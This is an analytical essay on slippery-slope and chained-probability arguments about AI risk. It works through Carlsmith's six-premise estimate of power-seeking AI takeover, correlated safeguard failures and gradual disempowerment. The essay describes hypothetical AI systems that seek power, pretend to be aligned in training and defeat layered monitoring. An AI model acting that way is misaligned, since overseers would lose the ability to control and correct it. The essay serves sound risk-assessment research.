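Volokh finds only the mechanisms involving cost and legal powers fairly plausible for guns. The cost mechanism looks weaker for AI, because a register helps less in finding very large data centers, which are hard to hide, than in finding guns scattered among millions of homes. The political mechanism could even make further rules less likely. If a rule drives out small developers, the companies that remain may be richer and better able to resist new rules.

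Slopes can also occur without anybody changing their mind. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022), a blog post drawn from the same article, imagines a country where marijuana is legal. Some people want to keep it legal, some want a ban with light enforcement, and some want a ban with harsh enforcement. Others prefer legality but, once a ban exists, want the police to enforce it strictly. Suppose 100 voters rank the options like this:

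| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Legal | Light ban | Harsh ban |
| 25 | Light ban | Legal | Harsh ban |
| 30 | Harsh ban | Light ban | Legal |
| 25 | Legal | Harsh ban | Light ban |

In a first vote, a light ban beats legality by 55 to 45. In a later vote, a harsh ban beats the light one by 55 to 45, even though legality would beat the harsh ban by 70 to 30 in a direct vote. The 25 voters whose first choice was the light ban end up with their last choice, and would have done better to vote for legality in the first vote. The same could happen with AI if people who oppose a licensing rule would still want it strictly enforced once it exists, so that honest companies do not lose out to cheats.

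So the argument against modest AI regulation can be reasonable, but somebody who says only that "regulation always grows" hasn't named a mechanism. Not regulating may also be a slippery slope, since a disaster in an unregulated industry could lead to much harsher emergency rules. There are ways to make slopes less slippery. Volokh suggests that constitutional limits can make people more willing to accept small restrictions by giving them less reason to fear large ones. He also suggests compromises that give each side something, so that neither gains momentum. For example, an AI reporting law could forbid officials to use the reports for any other purpose.

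### How a borderline case moves a boundary

One of the mechanisms, the change in what people regard as acceptable, has some experimental support. In a second experiment, Corner and colleagues gave 60 psychology students a fictional story about Finland, where areas with an unusually high number of large animal species qualified for "Outstanding Natural Beauty" status, which prevented anyone from building more housing there. The students read that areas with 224 and 259 species qualified and that areas with 114 and 149 did not.

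Half of the students did a classification task in which they learned that one more area qualified, then decided whether an area with 179 species should qualify too. For 15 of them, the extra area had 194 species, and 11 of the 15 accepted the area with 179. For the other 15, the extra area had 218 species, and none of them accepted the area with 179. This is understandable, because 179 is closer to 194 than to 149, the highest number that had failed, but closer to 149 than to 218.

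The remaining 30 students rated a slippery slope argument. In their version, a housing association did not much mind the extra area getting the status, but objected that the area with 179 species would get it next. The argument's average rating was 4 when the extra area had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. The students found the argument more convincing in the condition where other students had moved the boundary.

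In follow-up experiments reported in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011) found that the more similar the two ends of a slope were, the more likely people were to put them in the same category, and the stronger they found the argument. People's confidence in their classifications also predicted how strong they thought the argument was. This suggests that a slope from letting AI systems screen job applications to letting them screen loan applications is more plausible than one that ends with them commanding an army, unless there are many convincing steps in between.

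The evidence is still modest because the groups were small, the category was vague and invented, and the participants had nothing at stake. Most importantly, the Finnish experiment tested only one extension of the boundary, while a slide to disaster needs many. The experiment also suggests that a numerical threshold could keep the boundary from moving. If the rule had required at least 200 species, a student applying it would have rejected the area with 179, whatever the other examples were.

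### Safety work that postpones failure

Cappelen and Hawthorne, who co-wrote *AI Survival Stories*, also wrote *AI Safety* with Dever, which develops an argument that efforts to make AI safe could do harm. It describes a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will help her climb to a height from which the fall could kill her, so it would be wrong to give it to her.

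The AI version has four premises. First, there will be a safety failure, which the philosophers define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Second, the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go. Third, safety measures raise how powerful we should expect AI to be when it first fails. Fourth, we should not do what we expect to make things worse. It follows that we should not provide safety measures.

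This is a causal chain, though people might call it a slippery slope. A safety measure prevents an early failure, development continues, and the eventual failure involves a stronger system. These steps are not small and similar, and they don't require anyone to give up a principle or change an attitude. Cappelen and colleagues also mention a second mechanism, in which AI that seems safe attracts more funding and so becomes dangerous sooner.

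The mechanism is real, but whether it makes safety work harmful depends on what happens after an early failure. The climber's fall ends her climb. AI developers might carry on from where they were. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one would kill a million. Let p be the chance of the later failure if the early one happens, and q the chance of it if a safety measure prevents the early one. The expected deaths are

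without the measure: 10,000 + 1,000,000 × p

with the measure: 1,000,000 × q.

The measure does more harm than good only if q exceeds p by more than one percentage point. If the early disaster would have frightened people into being careful, so that p is 20% and q is 30%, the measure causes 90,000 more deaths on average. If the measure also works on stronger systems, so that q is only 15%, it prevents 60,000 deaths on average.

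Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures will keep up with the danger. They point out that fallible people have to implement the measures, that near-perfect safety requires much finer control than causing damage does, and that falling behind even briefly could be disastrous. These are good reasons to expect q to be high, but also reasons to expect p to be high, since developers who carry on after an early disaster will face the same problems. The argument is therefore strongest against measures that suppress small failures without helping to prevent large ones. It has much less force against measures like the handles they imagine attaching to the rock, which make a fall less likely and also give the climber something to grab if she slips.

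### Gradual loss of control

Some arguments about AI come closer to describing a real slippery slope. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose influence without a sudden seizure of power. Companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, consumers, taxpayers, voters and soldiers. As AI systems take over more of these roles, institutions have less need to respond to people. A company that keeps humans in charge may lose business to one that doesn't, so even managers who dislike the trend have a reason to follow it.

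Each replacement is a small change that resembles the previous one and can be reasonable on its own, as in LaFollette's structure. But competition, an ordinary cause, could push companies from one replacement to the next even if nobody changed their views about AI. The argument therefore needs economic evidence about whether firms that keep humans in charge lose to competitors, and political evidence about whether people who are losing economic importance can still protect themselves by voting.

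*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, in which an abrupt event destroys humanity or its prospects, with "accumulative" risks, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems is an existential catastrophe, but each makes the others harder to deal with.

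Kasirzadeh compares this to a boiling frog, which supposedly fails to notice that the water is getting hotter. Libertarians tell the same story about the loss of liberty, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)*. But much of the 2040 scenario is closer to LaFollette's cumulative effects than to a slope, because a hacked refrigerator does not make anyone more willing to accept mass unemployment. Surveillance is the most slope-like part. Governments watch citizens more closely, citizens resist, and governments respond with still more surveillance.

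For harms to accumulate, they have to arrive faster than society repairs them. Suppose AI causes 10 units of damage each year and society repairs a fifth of the existing damage each year. The damage will level off at 10/0.2 = 50 units, so if collapse requires 80 units, it won't happen. If society repairs only a tenth each year, the damage heads toward 100 and passes 80 on the way. Someone who argues for accumulative risk therefore has to show that AI weakens society's capacity for repair, not only that it causes many kinds of harm. Kasirzadeh describes plausible ways this could happen, such as the loss of a shared basis for public debate, but does not estimate how much damage would cause collapse.

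### Where a slide could stop

A gradual argument should be checked for points where the slide could stop. A stopping point is more credible if people can tell when they have reached it, if someone then has both the power and a motive to stop, and if stopping is still possible. Believing that the slide is inevitable can weaken that motive. In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball described a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that AI will take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He said that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Their belief could help bring about the next step if it discourages them from resisting.

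The Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) describes a November 2026 dispute over the view, held by some employees of the AI company Anthropic, that humanity should hand some authority to superintelligent systems. Critics told Axios that this would put us on a slippery slope to forfeiting free will. Supporters compared it to self-driving cars, saying that once statistics show AI to be the safer driver, people should drive far less. Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in favor of turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, though he had also said that humans should stay in charge in many cases.

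*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, a Newsweek article (Castro, 2026), reports that Amodei called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He accused Axios of blurring the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it do a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, even where giving up self-determination would be more efficient. Axios stood by its report.

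Amodei's distinction answers one version of the critics' argument. If better decisions were the only reason to let AI drive, the same reason would support letting it govern once it governed better. But people can let AI drive because it drives better and still insist that a government needs their consent, however competent the alternative. In Hinton's terms, letting AI drive does not break the principle needed to oppose letting it rule.

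Volokh's question is harder to answer. Some decisions, such as who receives a welfare payment or how to distribute resources in an economy, lie between governing and completing a task. According to Mills, Amodei himself suggested in a 2024 essay that AI systems might one day distribute an economy's resources. Corner's experiment gives some reason to expect that accepting one such case would make the next look more like a task. Competition could also move the line. Mills reports that Amodei has said democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is even more pessimistic, judging in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that every alternative to handing over control is either worse or severely unstable, apart from not building superintelligent AI at all.

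Amodei also named points in AI development at which to slow down or stop, including when AI systems help build their successors without adequate human supervision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude already wrote over 90% of the company's code in September. People could pass this point without deciding to, by reading less and less of what the model writes. A fixed requirement, such as a minimum share of changes that a person must understand before they take effect, would make it easier to notice when this is happening.

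## Writing out the steps and giving each a probability

Once each step has a mechanism, the next task is to write the steps down precisely enough to give each one a probability. Carlsmith's 2021 report is probably the best-known attempt to do this for AI takeover. It is a good example because Carlsmith gave a figure and a reason for every premise, so anyone who disagrees with the total can see which premises they disagree with.

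### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware." In plain words, he argues that by 2070:

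1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, of more than $1 trillion in total.
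5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

The table gives his 2021 figures. The third column is the running product, and the last is the chance that all the earlier steps hold and that step fails.

| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | All premises so far | Chain first breaks here |
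|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

About two-thirds of the chance of avoiding this disaster comes from two possibilities: that nobody can build such systems by 2070, and that making them safe won't be much harder than making them dangerous.

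The first figure came from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which drew on research at Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked. He left a 20% chance that the second premise was false, mainly because collections of specialized systems might do most of the tasks that seem to require an APS system. On the third, he thought that training systems hard against any visible power-seeking might help a lot. The gap between the fourth and fifth premises is large, since the fourth's threshold of $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He admitted that he had not thought very much about the sixth.

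These figures are one person's estimates from April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and later events bear on several of them. When Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% in May 2022, he did not publish new figures for the individual premises. Doubling the third premise to 80% would have been enough to bring the total above 10%, as would raising the first four to 77%, 95%, 48% and 77%. The AI researcher Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number much too low.

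### What "given the earlier premises" means

Every figure after the first is a conditional probability, and it is easy to estimate an unconditional one by mistake. For the fourth premise, the estimator has to assume that the first three are true, whatever doubts they have about them. In that world, companies can build APS systems and badly want to, and safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look fine. The fourth figure is the probability that some of these systems will then do more than $1 trillion of damage by seeking power.

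Carlsmith thought this premise became much more likely once he assumed the second and third, because people would then probably be building dangerous systems that somebody would be tempted to use. He expected the less responsible developers to start using them and the others to feel pressure to follow. His reasons for going no higher than 65% also assume the second and third premises. He expected a good number of warning shots first, meaning limited failures that reveal a danger before it becomes catastrophic, so the premise requires that people fail to respond to them adequately. The systems might also have short time horizons or limited abilities, and companies would have strong reasons to avoid such expensive mistakes.

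The third premise already accounts for the possibility that alignment turns out to be easy, so that possibility is not a reason to give the fourth premise a low probability. Someone who accepts all of Carlsmith's figures would put the overall chance of trillion-dollar damage at 13.5% or slightly more, say 15%, since it could also happen in a few other ways. If they entered that 15% as the fourth premise instead of 65%, the final product would fall from 5.1% to 1.2%. Their view of the future would be the same, but they would have counted their doubts about the first three premises twice.

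Readers can also assume too much. Carlsmith's definition only requires the systems to beat the best humans at some important tasks, so the first three premises can be true even if the systems are not better than humans at everything and cannot break into every computer. Someone who pictures an all-powerful machine when estimating the fifth premise will make its probability too high, unless they have a separate reason to expect such a machine.

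Conditioning on a premise also means asking what else would probably be true if the premise were true. For example, if alignment has turned out to be much harder, it may also be harder to repair a system that has started to cause trouble, which affects the probabilities of later steps.

### Choosing and wording the steps

All the premises in a chain need the same deadline. "AI systems will disempower humanity" has no clear probability if the speaker might mean this century or any time in the next million years. Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live long enough to see whether he was right. If APS systems first became possible in 2068, only two years would remain for the other steps, so the probabilities of the later premises must account for the chance that these systems arrive late. People who agree on how dangerous the systems are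 can still reach very different totals if they choose different dates. Carlsmith's implied risk by 2070, if APS systems do become feasible by then, is about 7.9%, which is his 5.1% total divided by the 65% he gives the first premise.

Each step should also contain only one event. The third premise contains at least two, that safe systems are much harder to build and that the dangerous ones look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith describes these as separate sources of his uncertainty. One person might give them 80% and 50%, and another 50% and 80%. Both would report 40% and seem to agree. But the first thinks alignment is probably hard and has more hope that people will notice that a system is unsafe, so better testing would look especially promising to them. The second has more hope that alignment will be easy, but less that anyone will notice if it isn't.

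It helps if someone could eventually observe whether a step had happened. The fourth premise is fairly easy to check because it sets a $1 trillion threshold. "Strong incentives" is harder to check. One reader might think it enough for companies to spend $1 billion a year on building APS systems, while another might require APS systems to be more profitable than every alternative design. These readers could give very different probabilities while expecting the same future. Carlsmith acknowledges that his premises are not precise enough for a prediction market. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the questionnaire for his reviewers, asks for rough figures anyway, on the grounds that even these are more useful than words like "plausible" or "unlikely." That seems right, but some of the disagreement among the reviewers may have been about what the premises meant.

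Each step should be necessary if the product is meant to be the probability of the outcome. One can test a step by supposing that it fails and asking whether the disaster could still happen. The second premise doesn't quite pass, since somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity. Nor does the third, because a developer might accidentally release a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to deploy. Systems that fall short of Carlsmith's definition might also seek power.

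Deleting an unnecessary step can change the probability of the steps that remain. Each remaining figure should be an average over the cases where the deleted step is true and the cases where it is false. Deleting the 80% for incentives and changing nothing else would raise the product from 5.1% to 6.4%. But this would treat alignment as equally likely to be much harder with or without strong incentives, and Carlsmith thought otherwise. In a version of the argument without the incentives premise, he lowered the alignment premise from 40% to 35%, because dangerous systems are less likely to look attractive if there is not much reason to want them. If the later figures stayed the same, the product would be about 5.6%.

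### Words that change their meaning

A chain can also go wrong if a word means one thing in one step and something stronger in the next. This could easily happen with Carlsmith's terms. A "fully" aligned system would not seek power in unintended ways under any circumstances, while a "practically" aligned one would not do so under the circumstances it will actually meet. Carlsmith expected full alignment to be very difficult, but his 40% for the third premise is about practical alignment, which might be much easier because people can limit what a system is able to do and where they use it. A reader who had full alignment in mind might well put that premise at 90%, which would raise the product to about 11.6% if the other figures stayed the same. But those figures would have to come down, because a system that would seek power only in situations it never meets does no damage.

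The short wording of the argument makes such mistakes more likely. The philosophers Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) published a shorter version of Carlsmith's report, with nearly the same argument, as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) takes the six premises directly from that chapter. The premises still cover the period to 2070, and in the chapter each is still conditional on those before it. They closely match the summary at the start of the 2021 report, which also uses the plain terms "aligned" and "misaligned" for systems and "high-impact" for power-seeking, without the $1 trillion figure. Carlsmith's estimate in the chapter is again above 10%.

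Thorstad restates the premises as unconditional claims. This matters little in a paper that mainly disputes the reasons for two of them, but anyone who wants to multiply the premises' probabilities has to restore the conditions.

Thorstad also gives an example of how the word "misaligned" can change its meaning. A system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned in the weak sense that its goals are not quite what people would want. It would not be surprising if every advanced system were misaligned to that degree, but nobody expects such a system to overthrow humanity. To do that, a system would need to be misaligned in a much stronger sense, for instance by placing far too little value on humans staying in control. Someone who uses the weak sense to show that misaligned systems are likely, and the strong sense to show that misaligned systems are deadly,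 has not shown that deadly systems are likely.

Carlsmith's full wording mostly avoids this, since the third premise is about systems that would seek power, and the tea-loving system need not. Thorstad also objects that even if AI systems will want some power, it doesn't follow that they will want enough to disempower everyone. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but this does not mean that Thorstad would rob a bank, let alone try to rule the world. I think this is a fair criticism of many informal versions of the argument. But Carlsmith's chain has separate premises for damaging power-seeking and for complete disempowerment, so there the objection is a reason to give the fourth and fifth premises lower probabilities, not a flaw in the chain's structure. Carlsmith allows that developers might remove a system's willingness to harm people directly without removing all of its unwanted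 power-seeking.

### Three premises, and survival instead of doom

Carlsmith worried that the number of premises might affect his answer. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that each extra premise pushes the total down. He therefore wrote a version with only three:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. Safe ones will be much more difficult to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy (35%).
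3. Deployed dangerous systems will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%).

The product is 4.55%, which he rounds to 5%. He also rewrote both versions so that the premises describe things going well. In the short survival version, there is a 35% chance that APS systems will not be feasible. If they are, there is a 65% chance that safe ones will not be much more difficult to build, and if they are, an 80% chance that the dangerous ones will not cause a catastrophe. Since any one of these is enough, the total is

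0.35 + (0.65 × 0.65) + (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80) ≈ 95%.

The long survival version has the figures 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%, and also comes to about 95%.

This agreement is weaker support than it looks. Every survival figure is 100% minus the matching figure for disaster, so the totals had to agree. The three-premise version is a slightly better test because it required some new judgments, but Carlsmith made them using the same evidence and tried to make all the versions consistent. Cross-checking of this kind can reveal a mistake in the calculation, but not a mistaken judgment shared by every version. Carlsmith found it somewhat helpful, but doubted that it did much to remove bias, since he had become used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

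A consistency check can still find errors. Any future in which all six premises are true is also one in which all three are true, so the three-premise version must be at least as probable as the six-premise one. But before rounding, the three-premise version comes to 4.55% and the six-premise version to 5.14%. Raising the last of the three premises from 20% to at least 22.6% would remove the conflict without changing any other figure. The error is tiny compared with Carlsmith's uncertainty, and it probably comes from using round numbers. In a chain with more extreme probabilities, the same check could expose a serious mistake.

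The survival wording also helps readers check their estimates. A reader who accepted "40% that alignment is much harder" without much thought may hesitate at "60% that it is not," which would mean they haven't yet settled on a figure.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah assigned probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah reports getting 3%, then about 4% after deciding that the fourth premise deserved a higher figure. This is more independent evidence than agreement between one person's own estimates, but it is still limited because Shah worked from Carlsmith's report and used the same premises. Both estimates would leave out anything missing from that list.

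### How far the total can move

When Carlsmith assigned low-end and high-end probabilities to the six premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

Fairly ordinary disagreements about the premises can produce a range this wide. Six premises at 46% each multiply to about 1%, at 61% each to about 5%, and at 86% each to about 40%. Few people can say with confidence whether an unprecedented event has a 46% or a 61% chance, yet choosing one over the other for all six premises changes the result fivefold. The decimal places in the table above are therefore only there to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and the chain is too imprecise to decide between 4% and 6%.

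Some premises affect the total much more than others. Raising either the third or the fifth from 40% to 80% doubles the total, while raising the sixth from 95% to certainty adds less than a third of a percentage point. Further research on the third and fifth could therefore change the total most.

Carlsmith did not say how likely the right figure was to fall between 1% and 40%, so the range is not a confidence interval. The 5% figure is also much closer to the bottom of the range than to the top. Someone who took 1%, 5% and 40% equally seriously would average about 15%. Carlsmith did not weight them equally, but he did say that the variation toward higher risk might be especially worrying.

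He had two more general doubts. The whole story seemed to him very specific, and such specific visions of the future are usually wrong. Also, most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI. He tried to allow for both doubts in his probabilities but admitted that this was difficult. A general doubt can mistakenly be applied to every premise. Cutting each of the six probabilities by a tenth would cut their product by almost half. Someone who wants to take a tenth off for general skepticism should do it once, at the end.

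Carlsmith also points out that his product, like that of any single chain, is a lower bound. He would have added perhaps a percentage point or two for catastrophes from power-seeking AI that do not fit all six premises. That addition leaves out other kinds of AI disaster, such as people using AI to seize power. But the product is a lower bound only if the six figures are right. If Carlsmith was too pessimistic about alignment, the true risk could be well below 5%.

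### Too few steps and too many

There is no correct number of steps. 80,000 Hours combines successful disempowerment and existential catastrophe in one claim, while Carlsmith separates them into two. Fewer steps are easier to remember and reduce the cumulative effect of people's reluctance to give high probabilities. But a short argument can leave conditions unstated. Cappelen and colleagues start from an argument with two premises, one of which is that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. That premise covers nearly everything people disagree about, including whether the systems are misaligned, whether anyone deploys them and whether anyone can stop them. Someone who finds it plausible at first may change their mind after seeing these conditions listed.

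Carlsmith defends his method by arguing that compressing the argument, or forecasting its conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen. He thought expanding it into many more premises might be valuable, but he did not attempt it.

Expanding a chain can create conditions that were never there, however. The fifth premise is an obvious candidate. In discussing how a system might gain power, Carlsmith describes 11 factors and mechanisms:

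- improving its own capabilities
- secrecy
- hacking
- computing power
- money
- automated factories and other infrastructure
- human labor
- social influence
- new technology
- coordination between copies
- the capacity for destruction

A system would not need all 11 of these. One that can pay people to work for it may not need robots, and one that can earn money legally may not need to hack anything. A critic who made each one a step and gave it a generous 80% would conclude that the fifth premise has less than a 9% chance of being true, rather than 40%. Making the probabilities conditional would not fix this error, because the product would still be the chance that the system uses all 11.

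A new step belongs in the chain only if the outcome depends on it and the earlier steps do not already guarantee it. If they do, its conditional probability is 100%, so including it does not change the overall probability.

Splitting a step should not change its probability unless the reader learns something by splitting it. If a reader gives the fifth premise 40%, then divides it into two necessary parts and finds that they multiply to 15%, one of the figures is wrong. The reader may have overlooked a real obstacle when judging the premise as a whole, in which case 15% is better. Or they may have given each part a cautious, middling figure without really imagining that the other had happened. The arithmetic can't show which mistake they made, so they have to go back and check the evidence for each part.

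## Handling steps that share a cause

Several steps in a chain often share a common cause, a background fact that raises or lowers their probabilities together. For example, if alignment is difficult, developers are more likely to build misaligned systems, miss the problem in testing, and fail when they try to fix it.

Multiplying probabilities works even when steps are correlated, because the chain rule is exact for any events as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. People get the wrong answer when they multiply unconditional probabilities, as in the traveler's 0.5%, or when they don't adjust the conditional ones enough for the earlier steps.

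Suppose a jar holds jelly beans of a single color, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue, and somebody draws ten. Each bean on its own has a one-in-three chance of being blue, and multiplying ten of these chances together suggests that the chance of all ten being blue is about 1 in 59,000. But if the first bean is blue, the others must be too, so the correct calculation is 1/3 × 1 × 1 and so on, which is 1/3. Someone who sees that the first bean matters, but raises the chance for each later one only to 1/2, gets about 1 in 1,500, which is still far too low because the conditional probabilities should be 1.

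No two steps toward an AI takeover are as tightly linked as the beans, but the mistake is common. *Correlation Neglect in Student-to-School Matching*, by the economists Rees-Jones, Shorrer and Tergiman, cites a growing body of evidence that many people struggle with decisions when the signals they receive partly reflect a common source.

### A model with two worlds

Suppose, using invented numbers, that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. Disaster happens only if all three safeguards fail: training to remove dangerous aims, tests to catch any that remain, and monitoring to stop a system that misbehaves. Each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing if alignment is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. In either case, the safeguards fail independently of one another.

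Overall, each safeguard fails 50% of the time. Someone who knows only that would multiply 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 and put the chance of all three failing at 12.5%. The true figure is

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%,

which is almost three times as high. The chain rule gives the same answer if each probability takes account of the earlier failures:

| Safeguard | Chance that alignment is hard, given earlier failures | Chance that this safeguard fails | Chance that all so far have failed |
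|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Tests | 90% | 82% | 41% |
| Monitoring | 98.8% | 89% | 36.5% |

Training fails nine times as often in the hard world as in the easy one, so if it fails, the chance that alignment is hard rises from 50% to 90%. The chance that the tests fail is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If the tests also fail, alignment is almost certainly hard, and the monitoring will probably fail too.

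Few people would arrive at 82% and 89% by intuition. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 60% and then 70% may think they have allowed generously for the earlier failures, but the three probabilities multiply to only 21%. It is usually easier to estimate how likely each safeguard is to fail if alignment is hard, then if it is easy, and combine the two results at the end.

How much a common cause raises the chance of all the steps happening depends on how strongly it affects each one. If each safeguard failed 60% of the time in the hard world and 40% in the easy one, each would still fail half the time overall, but the chance of all three failing would be 14%, hardly more than the 12.5% for independent failures. Adding a middling world also changes the result. If the hard, middling and easy worlds are equally likely, and each safeguard fails 90%, 50% and 10% of the time in them, the chance of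 all three safeguards failing is 28.5%. So saying that the steps are correlated does little to justify a higher estimate until somebody says what the common cause is and how strongly it affects each step.

In the original model, the probability that all three safeguards fail is about 73% of the probability that alignment is hard. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that alignment is hard should therefore put the chance of all three failing at about 15%. If two people accept the model's failure rates but disagree about the chance of all three failing, they must disagree about how likely alignment is to be hard. They could easily overlook this if they argued about the safeguards one at a time.

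The same error can exaggerate the danger. Suppose a pessimist says humanity will survive only if three things all go right, gives each a 50% chance, and multiplies them to put survival at 12.5%. If all three depend on whether alignment is easy, in the same way the safeguards do, the answer is again 36.5%.

### Safeguards that fail together

AI companies have adopted defense in depth, the engineering practice of using several redundant protections. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this practice depends on the protections failing for different reasons. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together one time in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, they will all fail together 10% of the time, so ten safeguards protect no better than one.

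To find out which case is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai considered which of seven conditions might make each of seven alignment techniques fail. One condition is that AI systems learn early in training to pretend to be aligned. Another is that judging whether work is good is no easier than doing it.

Three of the cheapest techniques share almost all their weaknesses. In one, people rate a model's answers and training steers it toward the highly rated ones. In another, an AI system does the rating. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outperform it. All three add to the standard way of training language models, and all depend on work being easier to judge than to do. Six of the seven techniques could also fail if systems generalize from their alignment training in dangerous ways, for instance by behaving well only in situations like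 those in training.

Shared weaknesses are a reason to expect a common cause, but a list of them doesn't show how strong that cause is, because it doesn't include how likely each condition is or how often a technique fails when the condition holds. Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory and expect later evidence to revise it.

They recommend that researchers often favor a technique whose weaknesses differ from those of the others over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. In the two-world model, adding a fourth safeguard like the first three lowers the chance of total failure from 36.5% to 32.8%. Adding one that fails 80% of the time, whether alignment is hard or easy, lowers it to 29.2%. This safeguard is less reliable on average than the others, which fail 50% of the time, but it is more likely to work when alignment is hard, which is when people need it.

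### The highest and lowest possible totals

If we know the unconditional probability of each step but not how the steps are related, we can still put limits on the probability that they all happen. It is at most the smallest of the individual probabilities, because the steps cannot all happen more often than the least likely one does. It is at least the sum of the probabilities minus (n − 1), where n is the number of steps, or zero if that is negative. For example, if three steps each have a 90% probability, each fails 10% of the time. At least one fails at most 30% of the time, which happens if no two ever fail together, so all three happen at least 70% of the time.

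| Steps | Lowest possible total | Total if independent | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at 90% | 70% | 72.9% | 90% |
| Six at 90% | 40% | 53.1% | 90% |
| Three at 50% | 0% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Ten at 10% | 0% | 0.00000001% | 10% |

Dependence therefore matters less when there are a few very likely steps, and can matter enormously when there are many uncertain ones.

The limits help catch inconsistent estimates. If a forecaster, answering separate questions, gives each of five claims a 95% chance but gives a 50% chance that all five are true, the estimates are inconsistent, because the chance that all five are true cannot be below 75%. The upper limit also settles some arguments about correlation. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance that anybody will build sufficiently capable systems by 2070 cannot consistently give more than 2% to a chain that requires them by then,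 however closely the other steps are linked.

Carlsmith's chain does not need these limits, because his figures are already conditional.

### When one failure makes the next less likely

Dependence can also lower the combined probability. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a serious AI accident this year and, overall, a 50% chance of one next year. An accident this year would frighten developers into being careful, lowering next year's chance to 20%. Without one, they would become complacent, and next year's chance would rise to 80%. The chance of an accident in both years is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, whereas multiplying the unconditional probabilities, as if the years were independent, gives 25%.

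A common cause and a corrective response can operate at the same time. In the example of the three safeguards, if the first one fails visibly but without disaster, and people respond by halving the failure rates of the other two, the chance that all three fail drops from 36.5% to 9.1%. That is lower than the 12.5% chance if the failures were independent. To bring the chance below 12.5%, and so outweigh the common cause, the response has to cut the later failure rates by a little over two-fifths.

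In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, one of Soares's main disagreements with Carlsmith is about how strongly people would respond to warnings. Soares expects few warning shots, because he thinks only a narrow range of ability would let a system do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to kill everyone. He also expects people to waste any warning they get, as he thinks they did with the coronavirus, which he calls a $10 trillion warning about pandemics. He predicted that it would not lead to a worldwide end to gain-of-function research, in which scientists deliberately make pathogens more dangerous, even though the benefits of that work are dubious and its only defenders are a handful of academics, who have far less money than AI's defenders.

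Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but he also pointed to the reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. He said that if a rogue AI system killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control, he could easily imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centers. According to a summary of his reply, Soares agreed that such an event might change people's minds, but thought it very unlikely that a system would do that much damage and still be brought under control.

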